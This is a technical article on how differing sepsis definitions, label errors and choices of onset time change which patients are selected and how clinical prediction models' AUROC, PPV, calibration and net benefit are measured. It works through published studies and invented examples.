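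Sepsis-3 selected so many patients partly because the patients admitted were so ill. About 60% of the admissions had a suspected infection, and 75% had a SOFA score of at least two, so the organ-damage requirement excluded few of those with a suspected infection. It would exclude many more on a general ward, so the gap between Sepsis-3 and the other rules in Boston may not hold elsewhere.

Cronbach's alpha in the Boston data ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, which the researchers called acceptable. The range probably refers to pairs of rules. If so, it corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.25 to 0.45, which most readers would find less reassuring.

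These rules differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Rhee, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Sepsis Surveillance Using Adult Sepsis Events Simplified eSOFA Criteria*, kept the evidence of infection the same (blood cultures and antibiotics) and changed only the measure of organ damage, using either a SOFA rise of two points or the short ASE list. Among 942,360 patients at 111 US hospitals, the SOFA version selected 57,242 and the ASE list 41,618. Alpha was 0.81, which the researchers described as good agreement. Alpha and the group sizes imply that about 34,000 patients met both definitions, or about 83% of the smaller group and 60% of the larger. The Jaccard index is therefore about 0.53, meaning that nearly half of the patients selected by either definition met only one.

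Two rules can also select about the same number of people but few of the same people. In *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments*, Ramgopal, Horvat and Adler (2022) used a national survey of emergency department visits. Explicit sepsis codes gave an estimated 450,000 adult visits a year between 2002 and 2018, and a version of the Angus rule gave 390,000. For three of those years, they could also apply quick SOFA (qSOFA), a bedside score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state, to patients with an infection. It gave 220,000 visits a year, with a wide margin of error.

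In those three years, 551 sampled visits met at least one of the rules. Only 17 of them (3%) met all three, and 463 (84%) met just one. In 2016 to 2018, the explicit codes selected 378 sampled visits and the Angus version selected 184, with 55 in common. From the yearly totals alone, the two sets of codes would have seemed to measure much the same thing.

The totals were similar partly because they averaged over a changing gap between the two definitions. In 2002 the Angus version gave 17.1 visits per 10,000 adults, more than twice the 7.9 given by the explicit codes. By 2018 the two rates were nearly equal, at 31.9 and 31.3, because the use of explicit codes had roughly quadrupled.

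Poor data probably explain some of the mismatch. The survey records vital signs only at triage, and the consciousness score that qSOFA needs was missing for about two thirds of visits in the years studied. But severity does not seem to explain it. Among admitted or transferred patients, Ramgopal and his co-authors found that 17 of 439 (4%) met all three rules.

The overlap between two rules also depends on the hospital. *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction* compared billing codes with clinical criteria close to those of ASE in 4.3 million encounters at 193 US hospitals. The share of clinically defined cases that the codes picked up ranged from 5% to 54% across hospitals. The written rules were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the patients and from how staff document and code. An overlap measured at one hospital, including those in the St. Louis figures,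 is therefore weak evidence about the overlap at another.

### When one group does contain the other

Some definitions are nested by design, so every patient who meets the stricter one also meets the broader one. Naqvi, Wendelboe and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological characteristics of paediatric COVID-19 and influenza co-infections in the United States*, counted patients aged 21 or younger who had both infections. Their strictest definition required positive laboratory tests for both viruses on the same day, and 7,934 patients met it. Their broadest accepted a positive test or a diagnosis code for each virus, up to 14 days apart, and 10,691 patients met it. Because the first group lies entirely within the second, their Jaccard index is the ratio of their sizes, 0.74, and the definitions disagree only on the 2,757 patients whom the broader one adds.

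Nesting can make a validation look better than it is. Naqvi and colleagues used the same-day laboratory definition as their reference standard and found that every other definition had a sensitivity of 100%. This was inevitable because each looser definition includes all the strict cases. The sensitivity does not account for children who had both viruses but were never tested. The PPV of their preferred definition, 77.2%, is likewise the size of the strict group divided by the 10,277 patients who met the preferred definition.

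Whether one sepsis definition selects a subset of the patients selected by another can depend on the patients studied, as with the original SOFA score and SOFA-2. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, SOFA selected 269 patients and SOFA-2 selected 249, all of them among the 269. On these figures, SOFA-2 looks slightly stricter than SOFA.

A much larger comparison does not support that. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied Sepsis-3 with the old SOFA score and with SOFA-2 to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection, from US and Dutch databases. Of these, 33,701 met the definition with both scores, 5,103 with SOFA-2 only, and 2,646 with the old score only. SOFA-2 selected more patients overall, but neither group contained the other.

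Most of the disagreements came from the lung and kidney scores. SOFA-2 allows a fingertip oxygen reading when no blood gas result is available, which adds some patients, but it gives the highest lung scores only to patients on advanced breathing support, which removes others. It also measures urine output relative to body weight, so heavier patients reach the threshold more easily.

The table ranks these comparisons by Jaccard index. The indices and kappas are calculated from the published counts or, for the 111 hospitals, from alpha.

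| Definitions compared | Cases under both | Cases under only one | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit codes and Angus version, US emergency departments, 2016–2018 | 55 | 452 | 0.11 | about 0.2 |
| Sepsis-3 and ASE, St. Louis | 7,763 | 18,518 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| SOFA and ASE organ criteria, same infection rule, 111 hospitals | about 34,000 | about 30,000 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Strictest and broadest co-infection definitions | 7,934 | 2,757 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
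| Sepsis-3 with SOFA and with SOFA-2, intensive care | 33,701 | 7,749 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3, 22 intensive care units | 501 | 97 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Raw agreement is higher between the two St. Louis rules (93.5%) than between the two SOFA versions (89.6%), even though the St. Louis rules share fewer than a third of their cases and the SOFA versions share most of theirs.

### Stricter groups are usually sicker

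Among the patient groups selected by the St. Louis rules, smaller groups had higher death rates. Sepsis-1, the original definition from the early 1990s, requires only an infection and signs of inflammation.

| Rule | Share of stays selected | Stays with a sepsis code at discharge | Died in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 | 11.3% | 37.4% | 13.6% |
| Sepsis-3 | 7.5% | 40.1% | 18.8% |
| Discharge codes | 7.2% | (the rule itself) | 20.4% |
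| SEP-1 | 4.8% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| ASE | 4.4% | 54.5% | 24.1% |

Mortality in the Boston intensive care data follows the same order, rising from 14.5% in the Sepsis-3 group to 30.1% among patients with explicit codes. In the 111-hospital comparison, mortality was 14.4% among patients selected using the SOFA criterion and 17.1% among those selected using the shorter ASE list.

The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) criteria favor gravely ill patients. They count the use of ventilators and vasopressors, which doctors reserve for very ill patients, and they require fewer days of antibiotics for patients who die, so a dying patient can qualify on less evidence than a recovering one. Billing codes probably favor the gravely ill too.

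In the results of Zhu and colleagues, Sepsis-3 with the old SOFA score and Sepsis-3 with SOFA-2 agree about the sickest patients and disagree about borderline ones. Of the patients who met both definitions, 15.6% died in intensive care, compared with 9.2% of those who met only the SOFA-2 version, 8.3% of those who met only the old version, and 6.7% of those who met neither. This pattern was clear in the two US databases, but in the Amsterdam database, which includes many patients recovering from planned surgery, the death rates in the two groups that met only one definition did not differ significantly from the rate in the group without sepsis.

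A strict definition can select patients with a high death rate and still leave out most of the deaths. In the Boston data, the explicit codes selected about 1,060 patients, of whom about 320 died. The Sepsis-3 group had about 840 deaths. Even if all 320 deaths in the coded group were also in the Sepsis-3 group, the codes left out about 520 Sepsis-3 deaths. Those patients matter to a hospital that wants an alert to prevent deaths.

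Two studies do not fit this pattern. In the emergency department survey, the explicit codes selected the largest group, which was also the sickest by some measures: 92% of these patients were admitted or transferred, compared with 75% under the Angus version. But far more of the Angus group had low blood pressure (54% against 13%), which is one of the Angus criteria, and the death rates were about the same, 9.0% and 10.2%. In the co-infection study, severity hardly changed from the strictest definition to the broadest. That makes sense, because the stricter definitions require better laboratory proof and closer timing, which have little to do with how ill the child is. Stricter definitions seem to select sicker patients mainly when the added requirement is itself a sign of severe illness or intensive treatment.

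### One name, several implementations

A programmer has to turn a written definition into code before it can be used to select patients. Two programs that both implement "Sepsis-3" can select different patients, because of a coding mistake or a deliberate choice.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, found an apparent mistake in Johnson's published code. The code accepted a culture taken at any time after the first antibiotic, but Sepsis-3 allows only 24 hours. Correcting this reduced the cohort from 11,791 admissions to 11,705, a change of less than 1%.

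The error had a tiny effect in this case, but it had time to spread to other work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients*, had already trained sixteen types of model on Sepsis-3 patients from the same 11,791 admissions, a count that matches the uncorrected version. The error was found only because the code was public, since a written description of the definition would not have revealed it. It could matter more among patients with long stays, who may have a first antibiotic in one week and an unrelated culture in the next.

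The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Its developers built it on the Boston database and tested it on a separate one with more than 3.3 million patients from many hospitals. They deliberately used what they called "slightly different implementations" of Sepsis-3 in the two databases, and critics asked whether they had really used one definition.

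Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the definition was the same and only the data extraction differed. In the Boston data, they set the extraction window around each patient's time of onset. The second database, on which they tested the system, was too large for that, so they included only patients whose sepsis began within 36 hours of entering intensive care and took the first 72 hours of data for each. This is a reasonable compromise, but it excludes everyone who developed sepsis later in the stay. They therefore tested the system on a narrower group of patients than the definition covers.

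In the same exchange, the critics put the prevalence of sepsis in the second database at 83.5% and the developers put it at about 10.4%. The developers wrote that they did not understand the higher figure. Both figures appear to use the same 107,450 sepsis cases. The developers divided by 1,030,013 patients, including 901,383 who had received no antibiotics or had no culture taken. Excluding those patients leaves a denominator of 128,630 and gives 83.5%. The critics' figure is therefore close to the share of patients with suspected infection who had sepsis, and the developers' figure is closer to the share of all intensive care patients. Prevalence under "Sepsis-3" can differ eightfold depending on which patients are in the denominator, even when the sepsis cases are the same.

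## Why each performance measure moves when the label changes

In an invented population, we can calculate exactly how each measure changes with the label. A hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 meet a strict definition of the outcome, another 300 meet only a broad one, and 9,500 meet neither. Everyone who meets the strict definition also meets the broad one, so switching definitions changes the labels of only the 300 who meet the broad one alone. Model A raises an alert for 1,260 patients.

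| Patient group | Patients | Alerts from model A | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cases | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Cases only under the broad definition | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Neither | 9,500 | 950 | 10% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,260 | 12.6% |

Under the strict label, the 150 alerts in the middle group are false alarms. Under the broad label they are correct.

| Measure | Strict label | Broad label |
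|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 62% |
| Specificity | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| PPV | 12.7% | 24.6% |
| AUROC, from this one threshold | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.0038 | 0.0204 |

The 1,260 alerts are the same in both columns. Switching from the strict label to the broad one nearly doubles the PPV and increases the net benefit more than fivefold, but lowers the sensitivity and AUROC. A developer who wanted to make the model look better could report the sensitivity from the strict label and the PPV from the broad one.

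Switching labels can change how many cases there are, what kind of patients count as cases, and how many of the labels are wrong. Each of these changes affects different performance measures.

### More cases

PPV is easiest to understand in terms of odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds that a randomly chosen patient is a case, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely an alert is for a case than for a non-case.

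- strict label: (200 / 9,800) × (0.80 / 0.112) = 0.0204 × 7.13 = 0.145, a PPV of 12.7%
- broad label: (500 / 9,500) × (0.62 / 0.10) = 0.0526 × 6.20 = 0.326, a PPV of 24.6%

Under the broad definition, the odds of being a case rise 2.6-fold and the likelihood ratio falls by 13%. Model A is therefore slightly worse at separating cases from non-cases, but its PPV nearly doubles because cases are more common.

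AUPRC inherits this dependence because it is an average of precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write precision at a given threshold as

precision = 1 − (share of non-cases) × (false positive rate) / (share of patients flagged)

For model A, the positive predictive value is 1 − 0.98 × 0.112 / 0.126 = 0.127 under the strict label and 1 − 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.126 = 0.246 under the broad one. AUPRC averages the positive predictive value over thresholds set at each case's score. AUROC depends only on the average false positive rate at those thresholds, so prevalence does not enter its formula. Suppose the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.85. Raising the prevalence from 2% to 5% then raises the AUPRC from about 0.18 to about 0.32 and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

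Because AUPRC divides by the share of patients flagged, and few patients have very high scores, a false positive among them lowers AUPRC much more than one at a lower score. McDermott and colleagues prove that, when one group of patients has far fewer cases than another, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group with more cases. In one of their simulations, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC lowered the AUROC in the low-prevalence group. A new definition that adds cases mainly on one ward would therefore also change which ward most affects a comparison of models by AUPRC.

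Calibration also changes with the number of cases. The predicted risks add up to the expected number of cases, and dividing the observed number by this sum gives the *observed-to-expected ratio*, which should be 1. In the ovarian cancer example that Van Calster and colleagues use, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumors than predicted. The same predicted risks cannot give a ratio of 1 under both the strict label (2% prevalence) and the broad one (5%). If model A's risks add up to 200, the ratio is 1 under the strict label and 2.5 under the broad one. If they add up to 500, it is 0.4 under the strict label and 1 under the broad one.

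Multiplying every predicted risk by 2.5 would correct the total but not the individual risks. For example, a model's risks might be right, on average, for cases that meet the strict definition, among both flagged and unflagged patients.

| | Strict cases observed | Risk after multiplying by 2.5 | Broad cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 12.7% | 31.7% | 24.6% |
| Patients without an alert | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

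The rescaled risks are too high for flagged patients and too low for the rest, because the added cases are spread more evenly over the scores than the strict cases are. To correct this, researchers would have to refit the relation between score and risk, not just its average level. Refitting does not change AUROC as long as a higher score still means a higher risk, because the patients' ranking stays the same.

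Net benefit changes for a related reason. At a threshold of 10%, where a false alarm costs one ninth of the value of a true alert, the two labels give

- strict label: 160/10,000 − (1,100/10,000) × 1/9 = 0.0038
- broad label: 310/10,000 − (950/10,000) × 1/9 = 0.0204

The largest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence to make studies comparable. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to this because prevalence is part of what makes a model useful. Even after this division, model A's result differs between labels, at 19% of the maximum under the strict label and 41% under the broad one.

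The net benefits of 0.0038 and 0.0204 differ only because of the 150 alerts in the middle group. Each of these alerts counts as a harm of one ninth under the strict label and as a full benefit under the broad one. Clinicians might reasonably put the value somewhere in between. If v is the value of alerting staff to one of these patients, relative to a strict case, the net benefit at 10% is 0.0054 + 0.015v, which is positive even if v is zero.

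At a threshold of 20%, whether the hospital should use model A depends on the label. Its net benefit is −0.0115 under the strict label and 0.0073 under the broad one, and it crosses zero when v is about 0.52. A clinician who accepts at most four false alarms per true alert should therefore keep model A only if an alert for a middle-group patient is worth at least about half as much as one for a strict case. Anyone who chooses an outcome definition implicitly makes this judgment about patient care.

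### A different kind of patient

AUROC does not depend on prevalence itself. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that it equals a model's accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences. This holds only if the types of cases and non-cases stay the same.

If the invented hospital's only patients were the 200 strict cases and the 9,500 who meet neither definition, model A would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and, with ties counted as half, an AUROC of 0.85. If the hospital also had 300 patients who were just as ill as the strict cases, model A would flag 240 of them. The PPV would rise from 14.4% to 29.6%, and the AUROC would stay at 0.85.

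The 300 patients whom the broad definition adds are not like that. Model A flags only half of them, so its AUROC for telling them from the 9,500 is 0.70. The AUROC under the broad label is an average weighted by the number of cases of each kind:

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.76

Under the strict label, the same 300 patients become non-cases, though they look rather ill. Model A separates the strict cases from them with an AUROC of only 0.65. But they make up just 3% of the non-cases, so the overall AUROC falls only from 0.85 to 0.84.

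Epidemiologists call this dependence on the kind of patient the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed where the disease is common typically has a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where it is rare. Model A shows the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 80% at a prevalence of 2% and 62% at 5%. The patterns differ because Usher-Smith and colleagues compare populations, and where a disease is common its cases also tend to be more severe. A broader definition instead raises the prevalence by adding milder cases.

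*Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* uses a made-up comparison of two ways of measuring cholesterol to separate the effect of severity from that of prevalence. Accuracy can be close to 100% in a sample of very ill and very healthy people and much lower in a sample of people near the cutoff, even when half of the people in each sample have the disease.

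Studies of real models show how large the effect of case mix can be:

- *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a study of a model for coronary heart disease in which the AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A wider range of ages makes it easier to rank people by risk.
- *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tested one model, for recovery after a type of brain hemorrhage, in many groups of patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.52, which is close to chance, to 0.84, with a mean of 0.74.

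Differences in case mix can change the AUROC, but *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* shows that it also falls when the relation between the predictors and the outcome is weaker in the new patients. A single test for a change in AUROC cannot distinguish between these two causes. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* reports that hospitals with different prevalences often have different kinds of patients, so AUROC and prevalence may move together without one causing the other.

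Some researchers avoid choosing between a strict and a broad label by leaving out the doubtful patients. In the invented hospital this gives an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the broad label and 0.84 for the strict one. The gain over the strict label depends on how many of the non-cases are doubtful. In an intensive care unit where half of them were like the middle group, the strict label would give 0.75, and dropping the doubtful patients would raise it to 0.85. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the higher one doesn't apply to a real ward, where the alert also goes off for the kind of patients the researchers removed.

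Leaving patients with uncertain outcomes out of testing can also hide differences between models. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies the prediction of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers trained ten models, each handling these patients differently, and tested them on patients whose outcome was known. The AUROCs were nearly indistinguishable, so the test gave no reason to prefer any method, although each rests on an assumption that is false or impossible to check.

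### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that both labels are right by their own definitions, but chart reviews show that automatic labels contain errors. If the errors are random in a certain sense, their effect on AUROC follows a simple formula.

Let a be the share of labeled cases that are not really cases, b the share of labeled non-cases that really are cases, and A the true AUROC. The observed AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen labeled case higher than a randomly chosen labeled non-case. Because either label can be wrong, there are four possible kinds of pair.

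| The labeled case is really | The labeled non-case is really | How often | Chance that the labeled case scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| a case | a non-case | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| a case | a case | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| a non-case | a non-case | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| a non-case | a case | ab | 1 − A |

Two patients of the same true kind are equally likely to come out on top, which explains the 0.5. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the model succeeds only when it ranks the true case below the true non-case. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

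observed AUROC = (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2

which rearranges to

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

The labeling errors shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the factor 1 − a − b. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general result that implies this one. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same factor for the balanced error, the average of the error rates among cases and among non-cases.

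If the true AUROC is 0.85, with a = 0.30 and b = 0.01, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.35 = 0.74. The value of a is realistic, since the physicians who checked the CDC-style surveillance criteria against Sepsis-3 confirmed about 70% of the cases. Most of the loss comes from the third row of the table, the pairs made up of two non-cases. These are nearly 30% of all pairs, and no model can rank them better than chance.

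A second model with a true AUROC of 0.88 would have an observed AUROC of 0.76. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02 but does not change sign, because both AUROCs move toward 0.5 by the same factor. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that the model with the higher expected AUROC also has the higher true AUROC when all the labeled cases are genuine but the remaining patients include some undetected ones. However, chance variation does not shrink with the gap, so a study needs roughly twice as many patients to detect the difference.

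Cases that the label misses can lower AUROC much less than false cases that it adds. Suppose 400 of 10,000 patients have the condition, and the label misses half of them at random but adds no false cases. Then b is 200/9,800, or 0.02, and an AUROC of 0.85 falls only to 0.84. PPV falls by half, because half of the correct alerts now count as false alarms, and a model with accurate risks appears to predict twice as many cases as there are. A stable AUROC is therefore not evidence that the label is complete.

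Label errors also change what a risk threshold means. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a rule for labels that are wrong at the same rate, f, in patients with and without the outcome. A true risk of t then corresponds to a labeled risk of t + f(1 − 2t). With 5% errors, a true risk of 10% becomes a labeled risk of 14%. A clinician who wants to act at a true risk of 10%, using a model calibrated to such labels, would have to set the alert at 14%.

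In principle, researchers can use the AUROC formula to calculate the true value from the observed one. Zawistowski, Sussman and colleagues (2017), in *Corrected ROC analysis for misclassified binary outcomes*, address this problem for risk models built from health records. However, the result depends heavily on a. An observed AUROC of 0.74 implies a true one of about 0.81 if a is 0.20, 0.85 if it is 0.30 and 0.91 if it is 0.40. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, note that a and b cannot be estimated from the labels alone without restrictive assumptions. The estimates have to come from chart review, and a review of a few dozen records will not reliably distinguish 0.20 from 0.40.

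### Errors that follow the score

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model's score within each true class. This means the true cases the label misses have the same distribution of scores as those it finds, and the non-cases it wrongly labels as cases have the same distribution as the other non-cases.

Changing the outcome definition violates this assumption. Suppose the strict label is the truth and the 300 extra broad cases are errors. Then a is 300/500, or 0.60, b is zero, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.64 under the broad label. The actual AUROC is 0.76 because the extra patients are not a random selection of non-cases. Model A flags 50% of them but only 10% of the other non-cases. If the broad label is the truth instead, the formula gives 0.75 under the strict label. The actual AUROC is 0.84 because the cases the strict label misses are milder and have lower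 scores.

Hospital labels also break the assumption because clinicians decide whom to test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as non-cases, and that many sepsis models use definitions that do this automatically. Clinicians order more tests for patients who look ill, and those patients also get high scores because the model uses much of the same information. A septic patient with very abnormal vital signs gets a culture and a lactate measurement and is labeled a case, while one with vague symptoms may get neither and be labeled a non-case, which makes the model's low score look correct.

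Suppose the broad definition is correct, so that there are 500 real cases, of which model A flags 310. Suppose also that the label misses 100 of the 500.

| | No missed cases | 100 missed at random | 100 missed, all without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62% | 62% | 77.5% |
| PPV | 24.6% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| AUROC, from this one threshold | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

When the label misses exactly the cases that the model misses, those failures are not counted as errors. The model's AUROC rises by 0.08 although the model has not improved.

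A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows the same effect. The reference test never gives a false positive but detects only half of the infected patients. If a new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and the two tests miss patients independently, its measured sensitivity is also 80%. If the tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

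*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) includes an example with label errors in both directions. Of 1,000 subjects, 100 are true cases. The classifier classifies 80% of the cases and 80% of the non-cases correctly, and the reference labels are wrong for 10% of each group. The label errors are either unrelated to the classifier's errors or fall on the same subjects. The AUROCs in the last row follow from Foody's counts.

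| | Perfect labels | 10% errors, unrelated | 10% errors, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| PPV | 31% | 35% | 65% |
| AUROC, from one threshold | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The formula gives 0.65 in both situations, which is right for unrelated errors and badly wrong for shared ones. PPV rises slightly even with unrelated errors because the labels now count 180 subjects as cases instead of 100. Foody found that when errors were shared and 30% of the labels were wrong, a classifier no better than chance could reach a correlation of 0.65 with the labels, although the true value was zero.

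Real labels probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and different kinds of error can have opposite effects. False cases created by precautionary antibiotics raise measured performance if those patients had high scores, while missed cases among high-scoring patients whom nobody tested lower it. Without a chart review that samples patients at different scores, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger.

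Uneven testing can also cost models their true order. Menon and colleagues write the chance that the label counts a patient as a case as

labeled risk = true risk × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true risk) × false-case rate

where both error rates can differ from patient to patient. Imagine a patient on a quiet ward with a true risk of 40% and a 60% chance that staff would miss the condition. With no false cases, the labeled risk is 16%. A closely monitored patient with a true risk of 25% and a miss rate of 10% has a labeled risk of 22.5%. A model that correctly puts the ward patient first will, on average, lose points for it, and a model that puts the monitored patient first will gain them.

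Menon and colleagues prove that label errors leave the ranking of patients by risk unchanged under certain conditions. The error rates must depend only on a patient's true risk and be highest for patients whose risk is near 50%, and the miss rate must not grow relative to the false-case rate as risk rises. These conditions are plausible for a human annotator who struggles with borderline images, but much less plausible for hospital records, where two patients with the same risk can have very different chances of getting a blood test. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a model with close to the best possible AUROC on the labels also has close to the best possible true AUROC. It does not guarantee that any two models rank in the same order on both measures.

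Testing can differ between groups of patients as well as between wards. Chang and colleagues examined a model trained on labels from two groups, one of which clinicians test less often at the same risk. If the groups are otherwise identical, the model ranks patients equally well in both. If their symptoms or risks differ, it can rank one group's patients less accurately, and it may underestimate the risk of the patients who already get too few tests. Clinicians who follow its predictions would then test them even less.

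A comparison of two models is distorted most when only one of them shares the label's errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated two tests measured against the same imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were only slightly biased in realistic settings, but strongly biased when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference and the other's did not. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes the same problem for AUROC in screening trials, where misclassified cases can make the gap between two tests look larger or smaller than it is. Such a bias could rank the wrong model first. In sepsis, a model that takes clinicians' orders as inputs is the most likely to share the label's errors, because the label also depends on those orders.

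## How time zero, exclusions and treatment decisions change the score

An early warning model has to raise its alert before the event, so the outcome definition must specify when the event began as well as who had it. Researchers call the start of the event *time zero*. They usually discard every score the model produced after time zero, and they exclude patients whose time zero comes on arrival or soon afterwards, because no alert could have reached staff in time. Moving time zero by a few hours therefore changes both the data the model can use and the patients in the test, even when exactly the same people count as having sepsis.

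### Where researchers put time zero

Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise in the SOFA score, but it does not specify which marks the onset. Some researchers use the time of the SOFA rise. Others use the first culture or antibiotic, when clinicians began to suspect an infection, and others use whichever came first. *DeepAISE* (2019), which describes a neural network for predicting sepsis, marks the onset only once both have happened.

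Suppose a patient enters intensive care at midnight. Her SOFA score rises by two points at 02:00, and staff take a first culture at 09:00 and start antibiotics soon after. Her time zero is 02:00 if researchers define it as the organ damage or the earlier of the two events, and 09:00 if they define it as the suspicion of infection or the later of the two. Many researchers exclude patients who develop sepsis within four hours of entering the unit, so she drops out of the study if time zero is 02:00. If it is 09:00, she stays in, and a high score from the model at 08:00 counts as an early warning, although her organs began to fail six hours earlier.

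Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, measured how much the choice of time zero matters. They trained three types of model on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, to estimate each hour whether a patient would develop sepsis within the next six. The models were boosted decision trees, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), and a modified version of the Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis. They trained and tested each model separately for three choices of time zero, excluding patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. This left between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition.

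The table gives the AUROCs. In the left half, each time zero has its own exclusions. For the right half, the researchers retrained the models after making the same exclusions for every time zero, removing everyone whose earlier event fell within the first four hours.

| Time zero | Trees | LSTM | Cox | Trees, common exclusions | LSTM, common exclusions | Cox, common exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
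| SOFA rise | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

With separate exclusions, changing time zero moved a model's AUROC by 0 to 0.06, while changing the model moved it by 0.01 to 0.05. The trees had the highest AUROC and the Cox model the lowest for every time zero. But the trees scored 0.829 on the hardest definition, below the Cox model's 0.844 on the easiest. If two teams had published these two results separately, a reader comparing the AUROCs would have preferred the weaker model. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.818 to 0.840 and 0.836 to 0.852), so the reversal is uncertain. But the comparison clearly hides the trees' advantage of 0.025 to 0.049 over the Cox model when both use the same definition.

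The common exclusions remove much of the difference between definitions. The gap between the easiest and the hardest time zero shrinks from 0.063 to 0.012 for the LSTM, from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model, and from 0.040 to 0.022 for the trees. The misleading comparison also disappears, because the Cox model now scores 0.795 on the easiest definition. For the LSTM and the Cox model, most of the original gap came from which patients stayed in the test. When suspicion sets time zero, the test keeps patients like the woman in the example, whose organ damage appeared within hours of admission but whose clinicians suspected an infection only later. These patients are probably easy to identify because their organ damage is in the data before time zero.

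Cohen and colleagues also varied the period around the suspected infection in which a SOFA rise counts. This changed the number of sepsis cases considerably but barely changed the models' ROC curves. Accepting cultures of body fluids other than blood had a larger effect, lowering the trees' AUROC from 0.832 to 0.816 for the SOFA rise, from 0.869 to 0.847 for suspected infection and from 0.829 to 0.801 for the earlier of the two.

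The researchers regard the SOFA rise as the most clinically meaningful time zero because sepsis is defined by organ dysfunction. They warn against choosing suspected infection just because models score higher when it is time zero. However, several parts of SOFA depend on laboratory tests that hospitals typically run once a day, so the recorded rise can come hours after the patient's condition changed.

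### Patients who arrive ill

Excluding patients who are already ill makes sense when testing whether a model can predict illness, but it can remove many of the cases. MIMIC-III has no precise treatment times from before intensive care, so Cohen and colleagues had to exclude patients who received antibiotics before entering the unit. They note that most patients admitted to intensive care with sepsis have organ damage before they arrive. Their AUROCs therefore apply only to the minority who fell ill in the unit, and an emergency department could not rely on them.

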